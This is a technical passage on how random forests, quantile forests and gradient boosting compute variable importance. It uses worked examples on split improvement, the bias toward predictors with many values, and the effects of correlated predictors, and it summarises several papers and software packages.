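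*Generalized Random Forests* (Athey, Tibshirani and Wager, 2016) describes a different way to choose splits. For the 0.9 quantile, the algorithm finds the 0.9 quantile of all the cases at a branching point and marks each case as above or below it. It then picks the split that makes the share of cases above as different as possible on the two sides. Splitting the invented data at $X_2 = 0.5$ leaves about 6.5% of cases above on one side and 13.5% on the other. Splitting at $X_1 = 0.5$ gives a smaller gap of about 5 percentage points, so the algorithm would split on $X_2$.

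Athey and colleagues grow one forest for all the quantiles of interest, with splits that respond to a change in any of them. Separate forests would take longer to compute and could produce quantiles that cross, such as a 0.8 quantile above the 0.9 quantile. But a single forest has only one importance score per predictor, so the score doesn't show which quantiles the predictor affects.

In the solar study, the two kinds of forest share the same top ten predictors, in nearly the same order. This suggests that the main predictors of average radiation were also the main predictors of its distribution. The evidence is weak, because the two software packages also calculate importance differently.

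Gradient boosting does use the pinball loss. Bakker and colleagues boosted each quantile separately, fitting each new tree to the negative gradient of the loss. They averaged the importance scores over all the trees in all the fits, although the separate fits could have given a ranking for each quantile.

### Importance as a difference in pinball loss

A more direct approach is to define a predictor's importance in a quantile forest as the pinball loss it saves. Nakamura and Shiraishi (2025), in *Asymptotic Theory and Phase Transitions for Variable Importance in Quantile Regression Forests*, define the importance of a set of predictors $S$ at quantile level $\tau$ as

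$$V_\tau(S) = E[\rho_\tau(Y - q_{\tau,-S}(X))] - E[\rho_\tau(Y - q_\tau(X))]$$

Here $q_\tau$ is the best possible forecast from all the predictors, and $q_{\tau,-S}$ is the best possible forecast without those in $S$. The importance is never negative, and adding predictors to $S$ cannot lower it. In the invented example, the importance at the 0.9 quantile is about 0.008 for $X_2$ and 0.005 for $X_1$.

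Nakamura and Shiraishi estimate it by splitting the data in half. They train two forests on the first half, one with the predictors in $S$ and one without them, and compare the forests' losses on the second half. The forests follow Athey and colleagues' design, in which each tree uses one part of its sample to choose the splits and another to make the forecasts.

Their main result is that a confidence interval for this estimate can be trusted if the subsample used to grow each tree grows slowly enough with the number of training cases, $n$. Each subsample is drawn at random and contains roughly $n^\beta$ cases. If $\beta$ is below 1/2, the estimate is approximately normally distributed around the true importance, and the usual interval works. If $\beta$ is above 1/2, the estimate still approaches the true importance as $n$ grows, but its systematic error is larger than its random error, so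 an ordinary confidence interval may almost never contain the true value. This systematic error arises because both forests forecast imperfectly, which adds to the loss of each, and the two additions generally don't cancel.

This conflicts with the needs of forecasting, where larger subsamples usually work better. The theory is about growth rates, so it sets no exact limit for a given dataset, but the solar study gives a sense of scale. It had 3,200 training cases, the square root of which is about 57, and Bakker and colleagues grew each tree on half the cases, or 1,600. Nakamura and Shiraishi derive a formula for the systematic error, which an analyst could estimate and subtract. Under standard smoothness conditions, this extends the valid range to $\beta$ below 2/3, or about 217 cases by the same rough conversion. They have not yet tested how well the correction works on real or simulated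 data.

Small subsamples may not be enough either. The theory also sets a minimum for $\beta$ so that the forecasts become accurate as the data grow. This minimum rises with the number of predictors, and once it exceeds 1/2, no subsample size makes the uncorrected interval valid.

The result also does not provide a test of whether a predictor has any importance at all, because it assumes that the loss saved varies from case to case, and a useless predictor saves nothing in any case. Noh and colleagues handled this situation separately for linear quantile regression. When the true score is zero, the estimate multiplied by the sample size follows a scaled chi-squared distribution, which is skewed to the right, instead of a normal one. An analyst can use that distribution to test whether a predictor matters at a given quantile, provided that the linear formula is correct and the noise does not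 depend on the predictors. The invented example violates the second condition, because $X_2$ matters there only by changing the noise.

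## Split improvement in random forests and gradient boosting

Bakker and colleagues ranked the predictors in their three tree-based methods by the "improvement" from each predictor's splits. Split improvement normally means the fall in squared error on the training data when a tree divides a group of cases in two.

### The improvement from a single split

A regression tree predicts the average outcome of each group, so a group's squared error is the sum of the squared distances between its outcomes and their mean. Suppose a split divides $n$ cases with mean $\bar y$ into a left group of $n_L$ cases with mean $\bar y_L$ and a right group of $n_R$ cases with mean $\bar y_R$. Moving each group's prediction from the overall mean to its own mean lowers the total squared error by

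$$\Delta = n_L(\bar y_L - \bar y)^2 + n_R(\bar y_R - \bar y)^2$$

The overall mean lies between the two group means, closer to that of the larger group. Its distance from the left mean is $n_R/n$ of the gap between them, and its distance from the right mean is $n_L/n$ of the gap. Substituting these gives

$$\Delta = \frac{n_L n_R}{n}(\bar y_L - \bar y_R)^2$$

Six cases with outcomes 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 have a mean of 6.5 and a squared error of 125.5. A split between 3 and 10 produces groups with means of 2 and 11, so it gains (3 × 3 / 6) × 9² = 121.5. A split one place earlier or later would gain only 75. After the split between 3 and 10, separating 1 from 2 and 3 gains (1 × 2 / 3) × 1.5² = 1.5, and separating 12 from 10 and 11 gains another 1.5.

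If predictor A makes the first split and predictor B makes the other two, A ranks above B on split improvement, 121.5 to 3, even though B makes more splits.

Improvement also depends on how many cases a split affects. An even split of 1,600 cases gains 100 times as much as an even split of 16 cases with the same gap between the means. The predictors a tree uses near the top therefore tend to score highest.

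### Adding up the splits

In a random forest with $T$ trees, the score of predictor $j$ is the total improvement from its splits, averaged over the trees:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \sum_{\text{splits on } j \text{ in tree } t} \Delta$$

Many authors divide this by the number of training cases and call the result the mean decrease in impurity (MDI). Impurity is a general word for how mixed the outcomes in a group are.

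If a tree keeps splitting until every leaf contains identical outcomes, no squared error remains, so the improvements add up to the initial squared error. In the example, the splits separating 2 from 3 and 10 from 11 each reduce the error by 0.5, so the total improvement is 121.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 125.5. Dividing by the six cases gives 20.9, the variance of the outcomes.

Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*, credit Scornet with the more general result that a tree's MDI scores, divided by the variance, add up to the tree's R² on its training data. They prove a version for single predictors, in which a predictor's MDI divided by the variance is the R² of a regression that uses only the splits on that predictor. With the first three splits of the example, this R² is 0.97 for A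 and 0.02 for B.

These sums don't carry over to gradient boosting, because the learning rate shrinks each tree's correction and later trees' gains count much of the same error again. Suppose a boosted model can use only A's split, with a learning rate of 0.1. The first tree gains 121.5, but the model applies only a tenth of its correction, so the gap between the two groups' average errors shrinks from 9 to 8.1. The second tree makes the same split and gains 1.5 × 8.1² = 98.4. Over 100 trees, the gains total about 639, about five times the squared error that the split could remove.

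Software often rescales the scores to add up to 100, which removes this total. With the original three splits, A would get 97.6 and B 2.4. The rescaled scores no longer show how good the model is, since their sum is 100 whether the model explains 2% of the variance or 98%.

Rescaling can also affect a ranking that averages scores from several fits, as in the solar study. Unless an analyst rescales each fit's scores first, the seasons and lead times with the most variable radiation have the most influence on the average.

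### What "improvement" means in each package

The three R packages that produced the tree models' lists define importance more differently than Bakker and colleagues suggest. The definitions below come from later documentation than the study used, so some details may have changed.

For the quantile forest, the score comes from the randomForest package, which offers two measures. R Documentation's *Extract variable importance measure* describes one as the total decrease in node impurity from a predictor's splits, averaged over all trees. For regression, the impurity is the squared error, so this is standard split improvement. The other is permutation importance, which shuffles a predictor's values and measures how much the error rises on cases the tree did not train on. Bakker and colleagues probably used split improvement, because they describe a score "considered over all splits where the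 corresponding predictor is chosen".

For generalized random forests, the score is the grf package's depth-weighted split count. By default, grf-labs' function looks only at the first four levels of each tree, which contain at most 15 splits, and uses a decay exponent of 2 to give less weight to deeper levels:

$$I_j = \frac{\sum_{d=1}^{4} d^{-2}\, N_{jd}/N_d}{\sum_{d=1}^{4} d^{-2}}$$

Here $N_{jd}$ is the number of splits on predictor $j$ at depth $d$ across the forest, and $N_d$ is the total number of splits at that depth. The top split of each tree accounts for 70% of the weight, and the next three levels account for 18%, 8% and 4%.

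This score depends on how often a predictor gives the best split, regardless of the margin. With a third of the predictors available at each split, as in the solar study, a predictor that is always best when available would be chosen for about 33% of the top splits. The second-best would be chosen for about 22%, and the third-best for about 15%. These shares would be the same whether the best predictor's improvement was 1% larger than the second's or ten times as large.

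An example in grf-labs' documentation shows that a predictor can score well above zero without having any effect. The example uses 250 cases and ten predictors, and the outcome is the first predictor multiplied by random noise. The first predictor affects only the outcome's spread and scores 0.31. The other nine have no effect, but each scores between 0.05 and 0.10, and together they account for 69% of the total.

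Bakker and colleagues used the gbm package for gradient boosting. For losses other than squared error, the package's importance score is the reduction in squared error "in predicting the gradient on each iteration" (Ridgeway, *Summary of a gbm object*), not in forecasting radiation. The gradient gives the direction in which to move each forecast to lower the loss, and how fast the loss would fall. For the pinball loss, it takes only two values: $\tau$ for an observation above the forecast and $-(1-\tau)$ for one below it (Ridgeway, *Generalized Boosted Models*).

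Suppose the current forecast for the 0.9 quantile is 600 watts per square metre. Observations of 601 and 900 both have the value 0.9, and observations of 599 and 100 both have the value −0.1. The two values are always exactly 1 apart, so the gap between two groups' means is the gap between their shares of cases above the forecast. If those shares are $p_L$ and $p_R$, the improvement is

$$\Delta = \frac{n_L n_R}{n}(p_L - p_R)^2$$

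A predictor therefore scores highly if its splits separate the cases above the current forecast from those below it, regardless of distance. For example, the median forecast might be 600 for two sets of observations, one with values 599, 599, 601 and 601 and the other with 300, 300, 900 and 900. A split that perfectly separates high from low gains 1 in both sets. If each side then predicted its own median, the total pinball loss would fall by 2 in the first set and by 600 in the second. Ridgeway's summary page describes the score as each predictor's influence "in reducing the loss function", which is only loosely true for quantiles.

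The size of the scores also depends on the quantile. At the median, half the cases lie above the forecast, so the variance of the gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. At the 0.98 quantile, it is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. A tree for the median can therefore gain up to 13 times as much as one for the outermost quantiles.

Whether this affects the solar ranking depends on which gbm function produced the scores. By default, the summary function rescales them to add up to 100, which would give each quantile equal weight in an average. The code in Ridgeway's *Methods for estimating relative influence* adds up each predictor's improvements over all trees and, by default, does not rescale the totals. Averaging those totals would produce a ranking that mostly reflects the middle quantiles.

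Despite these differences, the three tree lists agree on the top four predictors, so the order of those four does not depend on one package's definition. The lists differ more lower down, and the definitions could be part of the reason.

### Gain, cover and frequency in XGBoost

XGBoost, a widely used gradient boosting library, reports three scores for each predictor, each as a share of the total. Two of them are gain, the predictor's share of the total improvement, and frequency, its share of the splits. With squared error and no penalty on large corrections, gain uses the same formula as split improvement.

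XGBoost's reference page describes cover as a metric of the number of observations related to a predictor. More exactly, a split's cover is the number of cases that reach it, with each case weighted by the second derivative of the loss. For squared error, every case has the same weight, so cover is a count of cases. In the six-case example, six cases reach A's split and three reach each of B's splits, so the two predictors tie. The table gives each predictor's score before rescaling to shares.

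| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Split improvement (gain) | 121.5 | 3 |
| Split count (frequency) | 1 | 2 |
| Cover | 6 | 6 |
| grf's depth-weighted count | 0.70 | 0.18 |

The order of the predictors can also change on real data. XGBoost's introductory guide uses a trial with 84 arthritis patients and predicts which of them improved markedly. These are the shares of its five highest-ranked predictors by gain:

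| Predictor | Gain | Cover | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 62% | 67% | 67% |
| Received the treatment | 29% | 12% | 10% |
| Sex | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| Aged about 60 | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Aged about 30 | 2% | 8% | 5% |

Sex ranks third by gain but fifth by cover. Age accounts for 39 of the 58 splits and treatment for six, but the average split on treatment gained about three times as much as the average split on age. The guide recommends gain and advises against frequency "unless you know why you want to use it".

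### Predictors with many values get more chances

Age may have had an unfair advantage over treatment in that trial. The patients had 36 different ages, which allow 35 possible splits, while treatment allows only one. The tree algorithm tries every split and keeps the best, so a predictor with many values is more likely to produce a large improvement by luck.

The formula for split improvement shows how large this effect can be. If a predictor is unrelated to the outcome, a split at a threshold fixed in advance still gains $\sigma^2$ on average, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcome. The gain can't be negative because it is a square. With ten independent attempts, the best one gains about 3.8 times $\sigma^2$ on average. Neighbouring thresholds produce almost the same groups, so trying 1,599 thresholds is equivalent to making far fewer than 1,599 independent attempts, but still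 more than one.

A categorical feature with many categories can have the same advantage. If a tree can divide its categories into any two groups, a feature with three categories allows 3 different splits, and one with ten allows 511.

*Variable Importance Scores* (Loh and Zhou, 2021) credits White and Liu (1994) and Loh and Shih (1997) with the observation that trees are more likely to split on such predictors. Strobl and colleagues showed in 2007 that this tendency distorts importance scores in random forests. Loh and Zhou call a method unbiased if all predictors have the same average score when none of them is related to the outcome. They tested this on the records of 31,461 COVID-19 patients by shuffling the outcome, death in hospital, 1,000 times. Most of the predictors were yes-or-no variables, such as whether the patient had diabetes. The highest average scores from gbm were for three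 predictors with more than two values: age group, race and an illness index from 0 to 20. Across all their experiments, eight of the twelve methods they compared were biased.

Li and Melikechi (2026) prove in *Just Add Noise* that more data does not remove the bias. If no predictor is related to the outcome, the probability that a tree makes its first split on a continuous predictor approaches 1 as the number of cases grows. In trees of limited depth whose groups stay large enough, continuous predictors end up with all the importance.

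In the solar study, this bias would mainly affect the location predictors. Latitude, longitude and the three distances have one value per station, so they allow at most 29 thresholds, compared with up to 1,599 for a weather variable in a tree with 1,600 cases. None of the five is in any tree method's top ten. However, they are also missing from the stepwise top tens, which don't depend on thresholds, so the bias is probably not the main reason for their low ranking.

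### Noise in the training data also counts as improvement

A second bias arises because split improvement uses the same data to choose a split and to score it. Agarwal and colleagues call this "data snooping". A split that fits random noise counts as an improvement even if it worsens predictions on new data.

In a fully grown tree, the scores add up to the whole variance of the outcome, including the part that is pure noise, so some predictor has to get the credit for the noise. Li and Melikechi work out which one in a simple case. Let

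$$Y = X + Z + \varepsilon$$

where $X$ is continuous, $Z$ is either 1 or −1, $\varepsilon$ is noise, and all three are independent with a variance of 1. The two predictors matter equally, but with enough data $X$ gets two thirds of the importance and $Z$ gets one third. Once the tree has split on $Z$, every case in a branch has the same value of $Z$, so that branch can't use it again. All the remaining splits are on $X$, including those that only fit the noise.

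Larger leaves reduce this effect but don't remove it. Even if the splits were unrelated to the noise, leaves of five cases would absorb about a fifth of its variance, because each leaf's average includes the noise in its cases. The real share is higher because the algorithm chooses splits that fit the training outcomes, including their noise. Bakker and colleagues used a minimum node size of 5, so the forest's scores in their study probably contain considerable noise.

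### Corrections

One approach is to measure the score a useless predictor would get. Sandri and Zuccolotto (2008) added a shuffled copy of every predictor to the data and subtracted each copy's score from the original's. The R package ranger uses a faster version with a single shuffle, which makes the scores vary more between runs, so Loh and Zhou averaged them over 100 runs. Their own method, GUIDE, shuffles the outcome 300 times and divides each predictor's score by its average score on the shuffled data. Both ranger's version and GUIDE passed the COVID-19 test.

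Another approach is to score the splits on cases that the tree did not train on. *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance* (2023) does this for boosting. Across 60 datasets, selecting predictors by its corrected gain worked better on average than using ordinary gain, permutation importance or SHAP.

Agarwal and colleagues' correction, MDI+, builds on their finding that MDI is an R² on training data. For each tree in a trained forest, it works as follows:

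1. It turns each split into a new variable that records which side a case falls on, and adds the original predictors.
2. It fits a regression to these variables, with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small.
3. For each predictor, it predicts every case using only the variables that come from that predictor, with coefficients estimated without that case.
4. It compares these predictions with the true outcomes, using R² or another measure.

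The final score is the average over the trees. Because no case influences the coefficients used to predict it, fitting noise no longer raises the score in the same way.

Agarwal and colleagues tested MDI+ on an outcome that depended only on a yes-or-no predictor, which explained 10% of the variance in the regression version. The other four predictors were irrelevant but could take more values. Ordinary MDI was the only method tested that failed to identify the relevant predictor. In simulations based on real datasets, MDI+ was often more than 10% better than its closest competitor at ranking relevant predictors above irrelevant ones.

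MDI+ was also used to find genes that predict how cancer cells respond to 24 drugs, with data on 5,000 genes in 472 cell lines. Across 32 random divisions of the data, it had the fewest different genes in its top ten for 22 of the 24 drugs, so its rankings were the most stable. Nearly all the genes already known to predict the response to a drug ranked in its top five. The exception was MDM2 for the drug Nutlin-3, which MDI+ ranked 17th and ordinary MDI ranked 35th.

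These are good results, but MDI+ changes the model as well as the score. It measures importance in the regression from step 2, whose predictions were usually more accurate than the forest's. MDI+ is therefore better suited to finding relevant predictors than to describing a forest already in use.

Li and Melikechi's correction is much simpler. They add a tiny random number, between −0.0001 and 0.0001, to every value of each categorical predictor before training. A yes-or-no predictor then has as many distinct values as a continuous one, and a tree can still separate yes from no. The tree can then keep splitting on the added noise, so the predictor also gains some improvement by chance, as continuous predictors do. Across 51 datasets, adding the noise had almost no effect on prediction error.

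They tested it on simulated data with 200 cases, 25 continuous predictors and 25 yes-or-no predictors. Five predictors of each kind mattered. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen relevant predictor ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In the correlated settings, each continuous predictor is correlated with one yes-or-no predictor.

| Method | Independent, linear | Independent, nonlinear | Correlated, linear | Correlated, nonlinear |
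|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Random forest with added noise | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| XGBoost | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| XGBoost with added noise | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The ordinary forest regularly ranked all 25 continuous predictors above the yes-or-no ones. A ranking that did this but was otherwise perfect would score 0.75. Adding noise helped the forest in every setting but made little difference to XGBoost, possibly because boosted trees are usually shallower and fit less of the noise.

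The method also worked on data from 306 patients with bladder cancer, where the aim was to predict survival after 18 months. Cancer stage, which has only three levels, is a well-established predictor. Over 50 runs, its median rank among 425 predictors was 36th in an ordinary forest, behind dozens of continuous measurements of small RNA molecules, but first with added noise.

Adding noise makes the comparison between predictors fairer, but the scores still include credit for fitting noise. In the example with $X$ and $Z$, each predictor explains a third of the variance but gets half of the importance, because the remaining third is noise and the credit for fitting it is divided equally between them. A useless predictor would also score above zero, so the corrected scores are suitable for ranking predictors but can't show on their own which ones have any effect.

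## What correlated predictors do to each measure

When two predictors contain much of the same information, a model can use either one or both, and each native measure turns that choice into scores differently. A small invented example shows how:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + 1.5X_3 + \varepsilon$$

The three predictors and the noise $\varepsilon$ are all standard normal. We call $X_1$ and $X_2$ the twins because they have a correlation of 0.9. $X_3$ is independent of both.

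The variance of $Y$ is 7.05, of which 1 is noise. $X_1$ alone explains (1 + 0.9)² = 3.61, because it also stands in for most of $X_2$. $X_3$ explains 1.5² = 2.25. $X_1$ and $X_2$ together explain 3.8, so once one of them is in a model, the other adds only 0.19. Either one is therefore more useful than $X_3$ to a model that has neither, but far less useful than $X_3$ to a model that already has the other.

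### Regression coefficients

Linear regression ranks $X_3$ first, because its coefficient is 1.5 and each twin's is 1. A coefficient is the effect of changing one predictor while the others stay the same, but one twin rarely changes without the other. When $X_1$ is one unit higher, $X_2$ is on average 0.9 higher too, so $Y$ is 1.9 higher, compared with 1.5 higher when $X_3$ is one unit higher.

The correlation also multiplies the sampling variance of the twins' coefficients by 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3. With 100 cases, the standard error is about 0.10 for $X_3$ and 0.23 for each twin, so a twin's estimated coefficient could easily be 0.6 or 1.4. When one twin's estimate is too high, the other's is usually too low, and their sum has a standard error of about 0.10. The data therefore give a precise estimate of the twins' combined effect, but not of each twin's share. In about 5% of samples,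 one twin would have the largest coefficient of the three.

Here, quantile regression gives each predictor the same coefficient at every quantile, because the noise doesn't depend on the predictors. The ranking by R1, the share of the pinball loss that a model removes, depends on whether each predictor is used alone or added to the others. At the median, a twin has an R1 of 0.30 when used alone, and $X_3$ has 0.17. When each is added to a model that already contains the other two predictors, a twin removes only 8% of the remaining loss and $X_3$ removes 45%.

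### Selection counts and vote splitting

Forward selection starts with a twin, since 3.61 is more than 2.25. It then adds $X_3$, since 2.25 is more than 0.19. Chance differences between samples determine which twin comes first, so each does about half the time. The table gives the expected counts over 360 fits, each with 3,200 cases as in the solar study.

| Step limit | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
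| 1 | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| 2 | 180 | 180 | 360 |
| 3 | 360 | 360 | 360 |

Changing only the step limit can rank $X_3$ last, first or tied with the twins. With a limit of two, $X_3$ is selected twice as often as either twin, although either twin alone would predict $Y$ better than $X_3$ would.

The even division occurs only when the twins are almost equally useful. If their coefficients were 1.2 and 0.8, the stronger twin would come first in about 99.7% of fits. With a limit of two steps, the weaker twin would be selected in only about 1 in 360 fits, even though its coefficient is two thirds as large.

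Statisticians call the even case vote splitting. Faletto and Bien proved that it happens with the lasso in a simple setting. A hidden variable $Z$ affects the outcome, and the analyst has two proxies for it, each equal to $Z$ plus a little noise, as well as a third predictor that affects the outcome slightly less than $Z$ does:

$$y = \beta_Z Z + X_3 + \varepsilon, \qquad X_1 = Z + \zeta_1, \qquad X_2 = Z + \zeta_2$$

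As the penalty falls, predictors enter the lasso one at a time. By the theorem, as the sample grows and the proxies' noise shrinks at a set rate, one proxy almost certainly enters first and $X_3$ second. Each proxy's probability of entering first approaches one half. If stability selection keeps the first two predictors from each half-sample, the selection frequency therefore approaches 1 for $X_3$ and 1/2 for each proxy, even though either proxy alone predicts better than $X_3$ alone.

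The theorem applies only when $\beta_Z$ lies in a narrow range just above 1, and this range shrinks as the sample grows. The error term shrinks slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the sample size, so the theorem explains the pattern but doesn't predict the counts in a study of ordinary size.

In Faletto and Bien's simulation, vote splitting also occurred outside those conditions. They generated 200 cases with 100 predictors: ten proxies for a hidden variable with a coefficient of 1.5, ten independent predictors with coefficients from 1 down to 0.32, and 80 irrelevant ones. Each proxy had a correlation of 0.9 with the hidden variable. Across 1,000 repetitions, stability selection tended not to select the proxies, and at most model sizes it predicted worse than the lasso alone. It was also the most stable method at most model sizes because it repeatedly selected the same weaker predictors,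 so a stable list can leave out the most useful information in the data.

Their remedy is to count by cluster. The analyst first groups the correlated predictors, then records the share of half-samples in which the procedure selects at least one member of each group:

$$\hat\Theta(C) = \frac{1}{2B}\sum_{b=1}^{2B}\mathbf{1}\{C \cap S_b \neq \emptyset\}$$

Here $C$ is the cluster, $S_b$ is the set selected in half-sample $b$, and $B$ is the number of pairs of halves. In the example with a two-step limit, the cluster of twins would have a selection frequency of 100%, compared with 50% for each twin.

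$X_3$ would also have 100%, so the two would tie. Cluster counts can still tie at the 100% ceiling, as Faletto and Bien also found. Only two of their 1,000 repetitions produced a single top cluster, mostly because the proxies and the strongest independent predictor were both selected every time.

Cluster counts also depend on how the analyst draws the clusters. Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025), in *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*, describe a method that needs no clusters. A predictor gets partial credit for a fit that left it out, according to how closely the selected predictors can reproduce it. If a fit keeps $X_1$ and $X_3$, which together explain 81% of the variance of $X_2$, then $X_2$ gets 0.81 for that fit. Each twin would average about 0.91 over many fits, against 1 for $X_3$. On one synthetic dataset with a threshold of 0.8, ordinary stability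 selection kept no predictors and had a test error of 17.38. Cluster counts kept eight predictors, with an error of 9.20, and Zhang and colleagues' method kept twelve, with an error of 0.32.

### Trees and forests

A tree also splits first on a twin. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, show that splitting a normally distributed variable at its median captures 2/π of its variance, or about 64%. A first split on a twin therefore gains 0.64 × 3.61 = 2.30 per case, compared with 0.64 × 2.25 = 1.43 for a first split on $X_3$.

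If the tree splits on $X_1$ first, a split on $X_3$ still gains 1.43 in each branch, while the best split on either twin gains about 0.89, so both branches use $X_3$ next. At the third level, splits on the twins again gain more than splits on $X_3$. Their gains are almost equal, so the tree is about as likely to split on the twin it hasn't used yet as on $X_1$.

In a fully grown tree, ignoring credit for fitting noise, the total improvement from splits on $X_3$ is limited to its own 2.25 of variance, and the total from splits on the twins is limited to their joint 3.8. This is because $X_3$ is independent of the twins and its effect adds to theirs. If the twins share their credit equally, each gets 1.9 and $X_3$ ranks first. If one twin gets more than 59% of it, that twin ranks first. The ranking therefore depends on how the credit is divided between the twins, which has little to do with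 how much they matter.

The depth-weighted count from the grf package could rank the same forest differently. If every predictor is available at every split, all the top splits use one of the twins, and these splits have 70% of the weight. Each twin would score about 0.4 and $X_3$ about 0.2, although $X_3$ has more total improvement than either.

In a forest, the sharing depends largely on how many candidate predictors each split can choose from. Suppose one twin is always very slightly better than the other. These are the shares of top splits:

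| Candidates at each split | Better twin | Other twin | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| All 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

*Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) uses the term masking for the effect in the last row, where a slightly better predictor hides one that is nearly as good. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) notes that random candidate subsets reduce masking but may not eliminate it. With a single candidate there is no masking, but the predictor is then chosen at random.

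Sharing credit has the opposite drawback, because a predictor's score falls as the number of correlated predictors grows. Permutation importance has this problem too. When *Random Forests* (2008) added 20 correlated copies of one predictor, the highest score among the predictor and its copies was about a third of the predictor's original score. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) derives a similar decline mathematically.

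Correlation can even put irrelevant predictors at the top of a ranking. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulated $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$ with three further predictors that have no effect. Each of these three had a correlation of 0.8 with every other predictor, while $X_1$ and $X_2$ were correlated at 0.5 with each other. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the three irrelevant predictors had the highest split-improvement scores in the random forest.

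An irrelevant predictor can outrank the real ones here because it is correlated with both. Alone, it explains a variance of (0.8 + 0.8)² = 2.56, while $X_1$ alone explains (1 + 0.5)² = 2.25. When Fröhlich and colleagues raised the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ to 0.8, the variance explained by $X_1$ alone rose to 3.24 and the real predictors ranked first again.

Selection counts would fail in the same way. By a similar calculation, forward selection limited to three steps would pick all three irrelevant predictors and neither of the real ones. A regression on all five predictors would do better, since it would give the irrelevant ones coefficients near zero.

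### Boosting and the learning rate

In gradient boosting, each tree targets the remaining error, so the first choice affects the second. How strongly depends on the learning rate, $\eta$.

Suppose each tree is a stump, with a single split, and the first stump splits on $X_1$ at zero. The model then subtracts $\eta$ times that stump's correction from the error. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are on the same side of zero in about 86% of cases and on opposite sides in 14%, so the correction also removes part of what a split on $X_2$ would have gained. The gains from a second split at zero are

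$$X_1:\ 2.30\,(1-\eta)^2 \qquad X_2:\ 2.30\,(1-0.71\,\eta)^2 \qquad X_3:\ 1.43$$

where 0.71 is the difference between 86% and 14%, before rounding. Splits at other thresholds can gain more, so the table gives the best gain for each predictor.

| Second stump on | $\eta = 1$ | $\eta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$, the twin already used | 0.37 | 1.89 |
| $X_2$, the other twin | 0.37 | 1.98 |
| $X_3$ | 1.43 | 1.43 |

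The second stump splits on $X_3$ at a learning rate of 1 but on the other twin at 0.1, and the switch happens at about 0.3. At 0.1, the first stump has fitted little of the signal the twins share, and it has reduced its own predictor's gain the most.

The final ranking depends on the learning rate. At a learning rate of 1, the first twin gains 2.30 from its first split, more than the 2.25 that $X_3$ can gain in total, so it ranks first. The other twin can gain at most 1.50. At 0.1, the twins keep taking turns and end up with similar scores. Small steps inflate the total gains, as with the repeated split in the previous section, but by the same proportion for all three predictors. With enough trees, the ratio is again about 1.9 to 1.9 to 2.25, and $X_3$ ranks first.

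Averaging over fits can even out the scores of two nearly identical predictors, as a small learning rate does. If the predictor chosen first varies from fit to fit, their average scores are about equal even at a learning rate of 1.

### Do forests or boosted trees concentrate importance?

Published accounts disagree about how correlated predictors affect importance measures. The XGBoost documentation describes a case with two perfectly correlated predictors, A and B. In a random forest, about half the trees would use A and half B, which dilutes the importance of both. In boosting, "all the importance will be on feature A or on feature B", because later trees don't return to a relationship the model has already learned. The documentation adds that in practice it is not always so simple.

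McDonough, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the regulation of star formation within TNG100 galaxies on kpc-scales*, found the reverse. They trained both kinds of model to predict which regions of simulated galaxies had stopped forming stars, using strongly correlated predictors, such as the masses of a galaxy's stars, its central black hole and its surrounding halo. For galaxies at the centre of their halo, black hole mass accounted for 75% of the importance in the forest and 51% in XGBoost. For small satellite galaxies, halo mass accounted for 92% in the forest and 63% in XGBoost, while black hole mass accounted for 5% in the forest and 34% in XGBoost. They conclude that forests concentrate importance on the strongest predictor and that boosting spreads it out.

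The settings can explain most of this conflict. McDonough and colleagues made every predictor available at every split in their forest, which allows masking. Their XGBoost models had learning rates between 0.003 and 0.05 and trees of depth 1 to 3, so they learned in very small steps. XGBoost's documentation instead describes a forest that chooses at random between two identical predictors and a boosted model that learns the whole relationship at once. The worked example on the same page uses a learning rate of 1.

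The two galaxy scores are also different measures, since the forest's is split improvement and XGBoost's is a split count. McDonough and colleagues report no significant difference when they used gain instead of the split count, so this is probably not the main reason the scores disagree. They consider the forest more reliable for finding the main driver, and that may be true. But because of masking, the forest's 5% for black hole mass is weak evidence that black hole mass hardly matters in small satellites.

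Caraker and colleagues side with XGBoost's documentation. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, whose main theorem concerns the limits of any ranking of correlated predictors, they derive how much more often a boosted model splits on the first predictor it uses from a correlated group than on the others. With $T$ trees and a correlation of $\rho$, the split counts are

$$n_{\text{first}} = \frac{T}{2-\rho^2}, \qquad n_{\text{other}} = \frac{(1-\rho^2)\,T}{2-\rho^2}$$

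Dividing one by the other gives a ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, which is 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9. They checked the proof by computer, so the ratio does follow from the counts. The counts themselves are an assumption, supported by an approximate argument. They also measured the ratio in XGBoost models with 100 trees, 2,000 cases and two groups of five correlated predictors. Each column is for one level of correlation within the groups:

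| Tree depth | Correlation 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |

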